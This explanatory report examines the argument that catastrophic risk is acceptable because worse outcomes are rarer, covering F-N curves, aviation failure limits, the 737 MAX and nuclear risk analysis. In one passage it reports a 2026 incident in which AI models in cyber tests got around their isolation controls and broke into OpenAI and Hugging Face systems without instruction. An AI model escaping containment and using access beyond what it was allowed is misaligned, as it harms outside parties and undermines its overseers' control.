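# Arguing that catastrophic risk is acceptable because worse outcomes are rarer

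## What the argument claims and how its arithmetic works

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Engineers have since written them for military aircraft, cars, health care, tall buildings and, most recently, AI models.

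People who write safety cases usually accept a small remaining chance of disaster, often because worse outcomes happen less often. This report calls that reasoning the severity-rarity argument. According to it, small mishaps may happen every year and serious accidents once in a generation, but the very worst events are rare enough that people can live with the chance. Whether the argument holds for a particular system depends on how quickly frequency falls as severity grows, not just on whether it falls.

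### The vocabulary

Most of the terms come from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide that two international standards bodies wrote for people who draft technical standards. Harm means injury, or damage to health, property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a tank of chlorine. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, which engineers usually count in deaths, injuries or money. The probability depends on who is exposed to the hazard, how often something sets it off, and what chance people have to avoid or limit the damage. A chlorine tank beside a school therefore poses a much greater risk than the same hazard in a desert, because more people are exposed to it.

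Residual risk is the risk that remains after every chosen safeguard is in place. ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so a safe product still carries residual risk. They advise against using "safe" as a label because buyers may take it as a guarantee, and they prefer "protective helmet" to "safety helmet".

An acceptance criterion is the stated limit that a risk must stay under before anyone accepts it, such as a maximum frequency for accidents above a certain death toll. Safety engineers call the person or body that accepts the risk the risk owner. Feakins and colleagues explain that the risk owner either takes on the residual risk or spends more on reducing it.

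Autonomy is a system's capacity to choose and carry out a sequence of actions without a person approving each one. A pressure valve has no autonomy, but an AI agent has a good deal of it when it is told to repair a program and picks which files to open and which commands to run.

### A top claim and what holds it up

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, sketch a safety case for a general-purpose AI model that anyone with a free online account can use. Laid out from top to bottom, it runs roughly like this:

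- **Top claim:** the model does not pose unacceptable risk, where "unacceptable" means a chance of one in ten million or more per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people.
  - **Sub-claim:** the model is not capable enough to cause harm on that scale, even if it attempts to. (AI researchers call this an inability argument.)
    - **Narrower sub-claims:** for each dangerous capability, the model stays below a "red line" that marks the dangerous level.
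      - **Evidence:** the record of the expert consultation behind the red lines, the model's test results, a report from outside testers, and a forecast of how far the model could improve after release.

The case applies only to one model, with a specific set of safeguards and kind of access. Once the model's abilities grow past a stated margin, the case no longer holds and the developer must write a new one. The reviewer presumes the system is unsafe until persuaded otherwise by the argument.

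Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch as an illustration and do not claim that it would suffice. Its weakness is that the tests measure what a model can do, while the top claim concerns how often a thousand people die. Getting from the test scores to that frequency requires a further argument, which a longer list of passed tests does not provide. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges how hard it will be to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

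### The argument in four steps

When the top claim allows for some remaining chance of disaster, the severity-rarity argument usually takes this form:

1. Sort the possible outcomes into classes by severity, say 1 to 9 deaths, 10 to 99, 100 to 999 and so on.
2. Set a tolerable frequency for each class, lower for the worse classes.
3. Show that the actual frequency in each class is below its limit.
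4. Conclude that the residual risk is acceptable.

Aircraft certification works with a scale of this kind. The steps look mechanical, but a good deal depends on how people carry them out.

A frequency must be stated per some unit, such as a vehicle or a country. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, gives the example of a car with a 1-in-100,000 chance per year of killing someone through a technical failure. A driver may well accept that risk. A thousand such cars would cause one death per century on average, but 10 million would cause 100 deaths a year, even though each driver's risk is unchanged. The same car can therefore be acceptable under a per-vehicle criterion and unacceptable under a per-country one.

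Checking hazards one by one also misses their combined risk. Many industries place each hazard on a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. As TU Delft points out, the matrix generally leaves out the cumulative effect of several possible events. Fifty hazards can each fall in an acceptable square even when their combined risk is unacceptable.

The conclusion in step 4 also does not follow automatically. Dutch authorities compare the risk from industrial plants with a limit of this type, but they must still justify the remaining risk when a plant falls below the limit.

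### A norm and a fact

Step 2 is the norm that worse outcomes *must* be rarer, and step 3 is the factual claim that they *are* rarer, and by enough. People confuse the two because the same sentence can express either. For example, "Catastrophic failure is extremely improbable" might be a line in a design requirement or the finding of an investigation.

The norm is a matter of values, so test data cannot settle it. ISO/IEC tie tolerable risk to "the current values of society", and *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2025) calls acceptability a social notion, not a technical one, which depends on who bears the risk and what they get in return. Whether a system meets the norm is a factual question that values cannot answer. If a government forbids chemical plants to kill 1,000 people more than once in ten million years, the rule alone does not make any plant less dangerous, and an operator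 still needs evidence about its plant to show that it complies.

That evidence gets harder to find as the norm gets stricter. If accidents of some class happen at an average rate of r a year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(-rT), which drops to 5% when rT is about 3. So an operator who wants to show from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below once in a hundred years needs about 300 years of accident-free operation. A group of 300 similar plants could accumulate that in one year. For the one-in-ten-million limit in the AI sketch, the requirement is 30 million years.

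Nobody has a record like that, so engineers break the disaster into smaller steps that happen often enough to measure, and multiply their probabilities. Two safeguards that each fail once in 1,000 demands will fail together once in a million, provided that no single event disables both. A flood or a shared software error could cause such a "common-cause failure", and the true figure may then be much nearer to one in a thousand. For the worst classes of outcome, the factual claim therefore nearly always depends on a model of the system and is only as reliable as the model's assumptions.

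### How fast frequency has to fall

Risk analysts usually plot severity against frequency on an F-N curve, which gives the frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people. Every accident that kills at least 100 people also kills at least 10, so the curve cannot rise as N grows, whatever the technology. On such a curve, "worse is rarer" is therefore true almost by definition, and the informative part is how steeply the curve falls.

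TU Delft's *Risk Curve*, from the same textbook, gives the example of a system with two possible accidents. One kills 10 people and has a probability of 1 in 100 per year, and the other kills 100 and has a probability of 1 in 1,000 per year. The expected deaths are 10 × 0.01 + 100 × 0.001 = 0.2 a year. Each accident contributes half, because the second kills ten times as many people but is a tenth as likely.

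To see the general pattern, let accidents that kill N or more people occur

F(N) = C × N^(-a)

times a year. C is the yearly frequency of accidents with at least one death, and a sets how steeply frequency falls. When a is 1, a tenfold death toll is ten times rarer. When a is 0.5 it is only about three times rarer, and when a is 2 it is a hundred times rarer.

Now take a tenfold band of severity, from M deaths to 10M. Treating deaths as a continuous quantity, the yearly frequency of accidents with between n and n + dn deaths is the drop in F over that interval, or a × C × n^(-a-1) dn. Each such accident costs n lives. Multiplying by n and integrating from M to 10M gives the expected deaths per year from the band:

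D(M) = [a × C / (1 - a)] × [10^(1-a) - 1] × M^(1-a), if a is not 1

D(M) = C × ln 10, or about 2.3 × C, if a = 1

Only the last factor in the upper formula depends on M. Moving up one band therefore multiplies the expected deaths by 10^(1-a). That multiplier is above 1 if a is below 1, and below 1 if a is above 1. With C = 0.01, or one fatal accident per century, the expected deaths per year come out as follows:

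| Deaths in one accident | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 0.022 | 0.023 | 0.021 |
| 10 to 100 | 0.068 | 0.023 | 0.0065 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 0.22 | 0.023 | 0.0021 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 0.68 | 0.023 | 0.00065 |
| 1 million to 10 million | 22 | 0.023 | 0.00002 |

The top row barely differs between the columns, so someone who knew only about the small accidents could not tell the three systems apart. In the bottom row, the systems differ by a factor of about a million. At a = 0.5, accidents in the million-death band are a thousand times rarer than those in the one-death band but a million times deadlier, so they account for a thousand times as many expected deaths.

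If a is below 1, the largest disasters account for most of the expected deaths even though they are rarer. Counting accidents that kill up to ten million people, the a = 0.5 system has about 32 expected deaths a year. About 97% of its accidents kill fewer than 1,000 people, but preventing all of those would lower the expected deaths by only about 1%. A design under which no accident could kill more than 1,000 people would lower them by about 98%. Using a smaller chlorine tank is one way to limit the size of the worst accident. ISO/IEC rank such design changes above guards and warnings because guards can fail and people may ignore warnings.

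When a is above 1, the expected deaths in each band shrink fast enough to add up to a finite total, which is 0.03 deaths a year at a = 1.5. When a is 1 or less, the total keeps growing with every band, so the analyst can't calculate it without a limit on how bad the worst case can be. If the worst case is human extinction, some would call its severity unbounded, and then no frequency above zero would be low enough to make the risk acceptable.

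Some kinds of disaster have values of a below 1. The economist Robin Hanson collected published estimates for natural and human disasters in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (2007). Measured in deaths, a is about 1.35 for floods and 1.4 for tornadoes and terrorist attacks, but 0.58 for hurricanes, 0.41 for earthquakes and wars, and 0.26 for measles and whooping cough. At 0.41, a disaster with ten times the deaths is only about 2.6 times rarer, so each band adds nearly four times the expected deaths of the band below it. If this pattern continues to the top of the scale, most expected deaths from war come from wars that kill a large part of humanity.

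Much depends on that "if". Hanson says that the estimates hold only over the range of the data, which includes no event that killed most people, and that other researchers dispute whether a power law is the right curve. One alternative, the lognormal distribution, eventually falls faster than any power law. Data on wars and earthquakes also provide little evidence about a reactor or an AI model. Still, the figures show that the rarity of large events isn't enough to justify assuming a steep slope.

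The value of a also depends on how severity is measured. For earthquakes, it is about 1 when severity is measured by energy released and 0.41 when it is measured by deaths. Hanson tentatively suggests that large shocks also break down the social systems survivors depend on. Showing that large releases of energy or chemicals are suitably rare therefore doesn't show that large death tolls are.

### When one large disaster counts for more

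So far, each death has counted the same whether it comes alone or with 999 others. Many people think deaths that come together should count for more, and regulators often agree. TU Delft writes the usual limit as C/n^α, where α (alpha) is the steepness of the limit, not the steepness a of the actual frequencies. The limit is risk neutral when α = 1 and risk averse when α = 2, which requires accidents with ten times the deaths to be 100 times rarer. The Dutch limit for hazardous plants uses α = 2 and starts from one in 1,000 per year for a single death.

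A system that looks very good on small accidents can still fail a steep limit. Take a plant where accidents killing n or more people occur 0.000001/n times a year. At one death, the plant is a thousand times better than the Dutch limit. But its frequencies fall with a slope of only 1, so the margin shrinks as the death toll grows, disappears at 1,000 deaths, and beyond that the plant fails. Whenever a is smaller than α, the two lines must cross somewhere, and the system fails if accidents beyond that size can happen.

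The band calculation changes in the same direction. Suppose society counts an accident with N deaths as N^b units of harm, with b above 1. Moving up a band now multiplies the expected harm by 10^(b-a), so expected harm falls from one band to the next only if a is greater than b, whereas for a risk-neutral public a only has to be greater than 1. With b = 2 and a = 1.5, expected deaths shrink about threefold per band, but the harm as society counts it grows about threefold.

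Such formulas may not describe what people care about. *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* reviews empirical studies and finds that they don't adequately justify using any function of N, partly because accidents also signal what may happen in the future. A minor accident that reveals how poorly engineers understand a new technology could alarm people more than a train crash that kills many. This seems right, but it is a stronger objection to the exponent b than to the table above, because expected deaths are worth knowing whatever else people care about.

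Limit lines also have a logical defect, which Evans and Verlander pointed out in 1997. *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) restates it with an example. Each system is allowed 1/n accidents a year with n or more deaths. System 1 kills 10 people once every ten years and system 2 kills 100 people once a century, so both only just pass. If they are judged as a single system with a limit of 2/n, accidents with 10 or more deaths occur 0.11 times a year against a limit of 0.2. The pair then passes at 55% of the limit, although neither system has become safer. This happens because the result depends only on the point where a curve comes closest to its limit. Evans and Høj prefer to minimise the average harm over all accidents, which amounts to adding up a column of the table instead of checking each row.

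### What starts the chain of harm

The arithmetic doesn't explain why frequency should fall steeply with severity, but in a conventional machine there is often a good reason. If each tenfold increase in deaths requires one more safeguard to fail, and each safeguard fails independently with probability p, then frequency is multiplied by p from one band to the next, and a equals -log10(p). This makes a equal to 2 when safeguards fail one time in a hundred, 1 (the dividing line) when they fail one time in ten, and about 0.48 when they fail one time in three. In such a machine, the chain of harm starts with a component fault, such as a worn valve or a broken sensor, and engineers can test valves and count how many break.

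The reasoning changes when a person's decision starts the chain. The person may mean well, like a doctor who follows a bad recommendation from diagnostic software. Habli separates such indirect harm from cases where the AI system itself controls the equipment, as in a driverless car. Or the person may intend the harm, in which case engineers traditionally speak of security instead of safety. An attacker picks the size of the disaster in advance, looks for the weakest safeguard and tries again after a failure, so a large disaster no longer depends on several unlucky failures in a row. An analyst therefore learns very little by multiplying failure rates from ordinary use. The risk depends on how many people want to cause such harm, how able they are, and how much the system adds to their chances.

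Autonomy adds a third way for harm to start, through the system's own choice of action. A driverless car can brake when it should not, and an AI agent can pick a harmful way to finish a harmless task, though no part has broken and nobody wanted the result. How often this happens depends on what the system learned in training and on the situations it meets, for which there is no equivalent of a valve's failure rate. Thousands of copies of one model may also make the same choice in the same situation, which would remove the independence that made the slope steep. Developers already treat human intent and the system's own choices as separate problems. For example, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists both misuse and misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) as risks to guard against when releasing a model.

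An incident in 2026 had elements of all three. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company's models got around their isolation controls during internal cybersecurity tests and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Staff had decided to reduce the models' safeguards so that they could test the full range of cyber risks. The isolation controls were a component that failed. But nobody had told the agents to target Hugging Face. An engineer who recorded the incident as a component fault would repair the isolation controls and estimate how often they fail, but that estimate would be valid only until the agents found another way out.

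## Aircraft systems: worse failures must be less probable

The severity-rarity argument ought to work well for aircraft systems, where harm usually starts with a broken part. US regulators have also written it into law, in section 25.1309 of the federal aviation regulations for airliners. The matching rule for smaller aircraft, *§ 23.2510* (reprinted by CustomsMobile), requires "a logical and acceptable inverse relationship" between the probability of a failure and its severity.

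### The classes and their limits

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, rewrote section 25.1309 in 2024. The new text, in the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), sets limits on "failure conditions". A failure condition is a state of the aircraft caused by one or more failures or errors, such as the loss of all hydraulic pressure. Engineers classify it by its effect on the aircraft and on people, regardless of which part broke.

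The rule states its limits in words. The numbers come from a nonbinding FAA circular, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which describes one acceptable way to comply.

| Class | Effect of the failure | Permitted probability | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | None |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | Probable | 1 in 1,000 |
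| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work, possibly injuries | Remote | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | Extremely remote | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 1 in a billion |

To get the hourly figure, engineers predict how often the condition will occur over the whole life of every aircraft of the type, and divide by the hours those aircraft will fly. Each limit is "on the order of" the figure shown, and for the two worst classes the FAA lets the result exceed that figure by up to a factor of three. A calculated probability of one in a billion meets the limit for a catastrophic condition, but the design is still unacceptable if experience indicates that the condition can happen.

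The maximum allowed probability falls by a factor of 100 with each step up in severity from minor. This slope can't be compared with that of the Dutch limit for hazardous plants, because the lower classes are based on safety margins and workload instead of deaths. The top class has no upper end, so a failure that kills two people has the same probability limit as one that kills 400. This matters little for airliners, since the number of people aboard caps most death tolls. A regulator who used the scale for a technology without such a cap would be applying the same limit to a failure that kills a thousand people and one that kills a million.

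The scale covers failures, mistakes and outside events such as lightning and bird strikes. The FAA's definition of an outside event excludes sabotage, so the one-in-a-billion limit does not cover deliberate attacks.

### Where one in a billion comes from

The figure goes back to Concorde. In an appendix to its circular, the FAA recounts how the British aviation authority reasoned in the 1960s:

1. Severe accidents happen about once per million flight hours, or 10^-6 an hour.
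2. Roughly 10% of them result from the design of the aircraft's systems. That share is 10^-6 × 0.1 = 10^-7 an hour.
3. An aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions that its systems could cause. An equal share for each is 10^-7 / 100 = 10^-9 an hour.

The authority first wanted the combined probability of all catastrophic conditions to be below 10^-7. It found that analysing every hazard to prove this was onerous and not very practical, so it gave each condition a fixed probability limit instead. The FAA adopted the scheme in 1982 and has kept the numbers since.

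Dividing by 100 roughly solves the problem of fifty hazards that are individually acceptable but unacceptable together, as long as 100 is close to the actual number of conditions. An aircraft with 500 such conditions, all at their limit, would have a catastrophic system failure on average every two million hours, which is half the rate of all severe accidents in the 1960s. Checking each condition against its limit would not reveal this, because the shortcut was meant to avoid adding the conditions up.

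The starting point was also an estimate of how often aircraft crashed at the time, rather than a judgement of what passengers would tolerate. The FAA aimed only to keep catastrophic accidents from becoming more probable as designers added more safety-critical systems. It now says that the numbers are not accident-rate goals, and that it keeps them because aircraft designed this way have had an acceptable record. That record supports the design rules, engineering judgement and numbers together, but it is much weaker evidence that any particular calculated probability of one in a billion is correct.

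A larger fleet will have more failures at the same one-in-a-billion probability per flight hour. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) puts the chance of at least one such failure at about 10% for 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, which implies some 100 million flight hours. If all 100 conditions were at their limits, the same fleet would have about ten catastrophic failures on average, so an aircraft type with a good record must have most of its conditions well below the limit.

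### Why no single failure may be catastrophic

The rule forbids making an aircraft's safety depend on one extremely reliable part, which the one-in-a-billion limit alone would allow. Engineers must assume that any single component or connection can fail on any flight, "regardless of its probability", and must design the aircraft so that the result is not catastrophic. The 2024 text makes this a separate requirement. The older text, which LegalFix's *§ 25.1309* reproduces, required only that a condition preventing safe flight and landing be extremely improbable, and left the fail-safe principle to the FAA's guidance.

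The reason is that no maintenance record can confirm that a single part fails only once in a billion hours. The FAA says that data on component failures are usually too imprecise for accurate estimates. But suppose the main part fails once in a million hours, and its backup has a 1 in 1,000 chance of already being broken unnoticed. The chance of losing both is 10^-3 × 10^-6 = 10^-9 an hour, and an airline can check each of those two figures against experience.

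When two failures together would be catastrophic and one of them could stay hidden for more than one flight, the rule also limits each probability separately. The chance that the hidden failure is present must not exceed 1 in 1,000. With the hidden failure present, the remaining risk must still be "remote", or about 1 in 100,000 an hour. A backup with a 1 in 100 chance of being broken, paired with a main part that fails once in ten million hours, gives the same one-in-a-billion chance per hour but breaks the rule because the backup is too likely to be broken.

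Multiplying the probabilities of failures is valid only if the failures are independent, and the manufacturer has to show that they are. The FAA treats any set of failures that the manufacturer cannot show to be independent as a single failure. If two computers take their data from one sensor, their failures may therefore count as one. Manufacturers have to look for common causes such as fires, leaking fluids, lost power supplies, design errors, and a maintenance mistake repeated on both sides of the aircraft.

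The ban has exceptions. A manufacturer may disregard a failure if any knowledgeable, experienced person would unequivocally conclude that it would not occur. Other rules deal with a few failures that designers cannot fully contain, such as an engine rotor bursting through its casing. None of these exceptions lets a manufacturer justify a part by calculating how unlikely it is to fail. The ban probably protects passengers better than the one-in-a-billion limit does, because it still applies when someone has estimated a failure rate badly.

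### Why testing cannot show a billionth

The 300 accident-free years needed to confirm a limit of once in a hundred years follow from the statistical rule of three. After n independent trials without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, because at a rate of 3/n the chance of seeing no failures, (1 - 3/n)^n, is only about 5%. A thousand landings without a failure therefore show only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

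For a limit of 10^-9 an hour, n has to be three billion hours. One aircraft flying day and night would need about 342,000 years, and a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying 3,300 hours a year each would need about 900. By then the type would have gone out of service, and passengers would have been aboard during the test. The same formula sets the test mileage for driverless cars.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long testers would wait, on average, to see one failure in a program allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour flights. They would wait 1.14 million years with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

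They then examined two ways around the problem. One is to keep removing bugs, plot the improvement and extrapolate. In an experiment whose data they reused, the chance of failure per input was 0.98 after programmers had removed one bug and 0.0008 after six. A flight program that reads ten inputs a second needs a failure chance near 3 × 10^-15 per input. Even if the trend continued perfectly, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

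The other approach is to copy what works for hardware. Three teams write the same program separately, and a voting mechanism picks the majority answer. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, at least two fail together about 3 times in 10^12 runs. At one run a second, that is roughly one system failure in 100 million hours. Without independence, the chance of failure in an hour could be anything from zero to about 1 in 100.

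Independence is a doubtful assumption here, since programmers who work separately can make mistakes on the same difficult part of a problem. In the best-known experiment, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than they would expect if the versions failed independently. They could measure this because the program failed often enough, but a very reliable program would fail too rarely. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would most likely reveal no joint failure. Engineers who took this as proof of independence would then estimate a failure rate about 300 times lower than the true one.

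Littlewood and Strigini get to the same place by asking what a reasonable person should believe. Someone who starts with no opinion and watches a program run for t0 hours without failing should put the chance that it runs for another t hours at

t0 / (t0 + t)

With t equal to t0, this probability is one half. Even odds of surviving a billion hours therefore require a billion hours of failure-free running. An assessor who already trusts the program needs less testing, but the conclusion then depends largely on that trust. In one of their examples, the target is a million hours and the test lasts 1,000, so the assessor has to more or less believe from the outset that the program will meet the target.

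Faster computers have eased one part of this problem. Littlewood and Strigini return to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and accept that engineers can now simulate very large amounts of testing. They question instead whether the simulator, and the program that marks the answers right or wrong, can be trusted. Neither pair of researchers argues that extremely reliable software cannot exist. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990, but they argue that nobody could have known in advance that the switches would be so reliable.

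### What engineers use instead for software

Engineers can test every state of a simple system, but complex systems have too many states, so the FAA accepts "development assurance" instead. This is planned work to find and correct errors in the requirements, the design and the finished system. Engineers check that the requirements are complete, that the design meets them, and that a fault in one place cannot spread. The more severe the possible effect of a failure, the more rigorous this work must be. DO-178, an aviation industry standard, specifies the work required for software.

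Severity thus determines how strictly people must work, but the standard sets no numerical failure rate. Its drafters looked for ways to estimate the probability of software errors and left out a numerical requirement because they did not have enough confidence in the available methods.

Littlewood and Strigini object that this amounts to demanding a very low failure probability, conceding that nobody can prove it, and then certifying the software by "some other, insufficient method". A strict process shows how hard people looked for errors, but not how many they missed or how often those will matter. Even a good track record for the process provides limited assurance. If a process has produced a sufficiently reliable program n times out of n, and the assessor started with no opinion, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, there is still a 1 in 12 chance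 that the eleventh program falls short, and few processes have even ten confirmed successes at this level.

In 2011 they found little hard evidence that the recommended practices make failure less likely, and complained that the industry does not collect such evidence, for example on how often formally proved properties turn out to be false. They also noticed others using their argument to defend the existing system: if nobody can demonstrate a billionth, then DO-178 was right not to ask for one. That is a valid objection to requiring a number that no one can supply, but it gives no reason to believe that the software meets the number, as the severity-rarity argument requires. For aircraft software, step 3 of that argument, showing that the actual frequency is below the limit, has no direct evidence to support it before the aircraft enters service.

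### The Boeing 737 MAX

Engineers assign each failure a severity class at the start, and the limit on probability, the ban on single failures, the depth of analysis and the strictness of software development all depend on that class. This judgement, which the FAA says is necessarily qualitative, was wrong on the 737 MAX.

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and at steep angles to the airflow they tended to push its nose up. Boeing added a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. When the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted and a sensor showed too steep an angle, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down. If a pilot trimmed the nose back up with the switches on the control wheel and the sensor still showed too steep an angle, MCAS acted again five seconds later. A reading from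 one of the two sensors was enough to activate it.

According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), Boeing classified the risk of MCAS activating when it should not as "major" in normal flight, even if MCAS moved the stabiliser as far as it could. In March 2016 Boeing decided to change how MCAS worked at low speed. Pilots tried the revised function in a simulator, and Boeing kept the same classification.

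The class rested on what Boeing assumed pilots would do, and FAA guidance supported those assumptions:

- Pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counter it with the ordinary controls.
- Doing so would take no exceptional skill or strength.
- They would act at once to relieve the force on the control column.
- If the movement continued, they would follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes switching off the electric trim.

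Boeing tested pilots' reactions in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, without simulating the fault that would cause the movement. In a real aircraft, a false reading from the angle sensor also shakes the pilot's control column to warn of a stall and triggers warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree. The pilots in the simulator did not have to deal with these warnings.

On 29 October 2018, one sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the other. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew countered every push until the last few. All 189 people aboard died. On the aircraft's previous flight, another crew had faced the same fault, worked out after several pushes that switching off the electric trim would stop them, and flown on to their destination. On 10 March 2019, a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 read 59 degrees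 higher than the other. The flight data suggest that the crew switched off the trim, but the aircraft was already badly out of balance, and the trim appears to have been switched back on later. MCAS acted again, and 157 people died, bringing the total for the two crashes to 346.

The NTSB concluded that the crews on all three flights responded differently from one another and from what Boeing had assumed. It also faulted FAA guidance for allowing such assumptions without clear direction on how to account for several alerts going off at once. The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA, and Aerospace America reports that these included testing how pilots respond with every possible alert and indication present.

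The "major" label had loosened the safety requirements for MCAS in several ways. The FAA's scale allows 1 major failure in 100,000 flight hours but only 1 catastrophic failure in a billion, so the limit was 10,000 times looser. Boeing had to show the FAA only that the systems behind MCAS met the requirements for a major hazard. Under the current circular, a service record and a design review can be enough for that class, while a catastrophic condition normally requires a detailed quantitative analysis. The fail-safe principle rules out single failures only where the result would be catastrophic, so the label also allowed MCAS to depend on one sensor.

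The case therefore supports the idea that misjudging a failure's severity leads directly to the wrong limit on how often it may occur. The severity class also depended on an unstated probability, the chance q that a crew fails to recover from unwanted MCAS action. Boeing's assumptions in effect set q to zero. If unwanted action is allowed to occur 10^-5 times an hour, crashes occur 10^-5 × q times an hour, so keeping them below 10^-9 an hour requires q to be no more than 1 in 10,000.

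Two of the three flights that the NTSB describes ended in a crash. If q were 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least two crashes in three flights on which MCAS misfired would be about 3 in 100 million. Investigators examined these flights because of the crashes, so two-thirds can't be used as an estimate of q. But for the crash rate to be as low as 1 in 10,000, MCAS would have to have misfired on about 20,000 other flights, with the crew recovering each time.

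After the accidents, Boeing developed a software update with additional layers of protection. The FAA has also tightened its guidance: the 2024 circular tells manufacturers to verify that pilots will recognise a warning, and to consider what happens if they respond late or not at all. But it still treats numerical estimates of crew error as infeasible. If a failure is recognisable and the workload is not excessive, the manufacturer may count the pilots' corrective action as successful, so q can still be left out of the calculation.

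## Nuclear plants: limits drawn as curves of frequency against deaths

Aviation regulators can apply one limit to every catastrophic failure because the number of seats caps most death tolls. A reactor accident has no such cap, and may hurt nobody or expose a city to radiation, depending on how much material escapes and which way the wind blows. Nuclear engineers therefore wanted a limit that tightens as accidents get worse, and in the 1960s they began to draw it as a curve.

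### Farmer's curve

Until then, designers divided accidents into "credible" ones, which a plant had to withstand, and "incredible" ones, which they could ignore. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (2016), Bartel's history of the subject, gives the loss of outside power as an example of a credible accident and a meteor strike as an incredible one. Engineers drew the boundary by judgement, without calculating probabilities. For further protection, a committee under the physicist Edward Teller proposed in the late 1940s that each reactor have an empty zone around it, with a radius in miles of 0.01 times the square root of its power in kilowatts. A 250-megawatt reactor needed five miles, and the zones soon extended beyond the borders of Hanford, the huge site where the US government made plutonium.

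F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority argued in 1967 that no sharp boundary separates credible accidents from incredible ones. He proposed plotting every possible accident on a graph, with the size of its radioactive release on one axis and its frequency on the other, both on logarithmic scales. All the points had to lie below a sloping line.

The slope expresses how much worse people consider a large release than a small one. A slope of 1 weights releases in proportion to their size, so a release ten times as large must be ten times rarer. Farmer used a slope of 1.5, under which it must be about 32 times rarer. He chose that figure as a matter of policy, and reactor physics does not require it.

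Beattie (1975) assumed a reactor that conformed to Farmer's line, calculated the highest risk to any one member of the public, and suggested that it would be negligible. A line that limits accidents one at a time does not limit their sum, however. Okrent (1975) wrote the sum as

R = ∫ c × g(c) dc

where g(c) dc is the yearly number of releases between c and c + dc, and R is the total release per year. To calculate g(c), engineers need a way to estimate how often accidents happen that nobody has seen.

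### How engineers get the points

Engineers use two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts from one fault and follows what happens next, branching wherever a safety system can work or fail. A fault tree starts from the failure of a system and works back to the combinations of smaller failures that would cause it. Engineers have records of broken pumps and valves, so they can estimate a failure rate for a system that has never failed.

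Take an invented plant where a large cooling pipe breaks once in 500 years. Emergency cooling fails if both of its pumps fail, or if the power supply that they share fails. Let each pump fail 1 time in 100 and the power supply 4 times in 10,000. The fault tree then gives a failure chance of about

0.01 × 0.01 + 0.0004 = 0.0005

If the cooling fails, the core melts. The containment, a sealed building around the reactor, then holds nine times out of ten, and the wind blows towards a nearby town one time in five. Multiplying along the branches of the event tree gives these results:

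| After the pipe breaks | Frequency per year | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling works | about 1 in 500 | 0 |
| Core melts, containment holds | 0.002 × 0.0005 × 0.9 = 9 in 10 million | 0 |
| Containment fails, wind blows away from the town | 0.002 × 0.0005 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 8 in 100 million | 10 |
| Containment fails, wind blows towards the town | 0.002 × 0.0005 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 2 in 100 million | 200 |

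Adding the frequencies from the bottom row up gives the points on the F-N curve. Accidents with 200 or more deaths happen 2 times in 100 million years, and accidents with 10 or more deaths happen 10 times in the same period.

The multiplication assumes the failures are independent. Suppose an earthquake breaks the pipe, the pumps and the containment together once in a million years. Core melts then become twice as frequent, but accidents with 10 or more deaths become 11 times as frequent. A common-cause failure tends to distort the figures for the worst accidents most, because engineers reach those figures by multiplying the most small numbers.

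The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which promoted and regulated nuclear power, ran into this problem in 1965. A contractor estimated the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident at between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million billion per year. At the lower probability, a reactor would run on average for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before a major accident. Bartel reports that the AEC blamed the uncertainty in estimating common-cause accidents and never published the work.

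### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1970 Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska asked to see the unpublished work. The AEC refused but promised a new study, led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. His team of about 60 people took three years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had by then replaced the AEC as regulator, published the results as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually known by its report number, WASH-1400.

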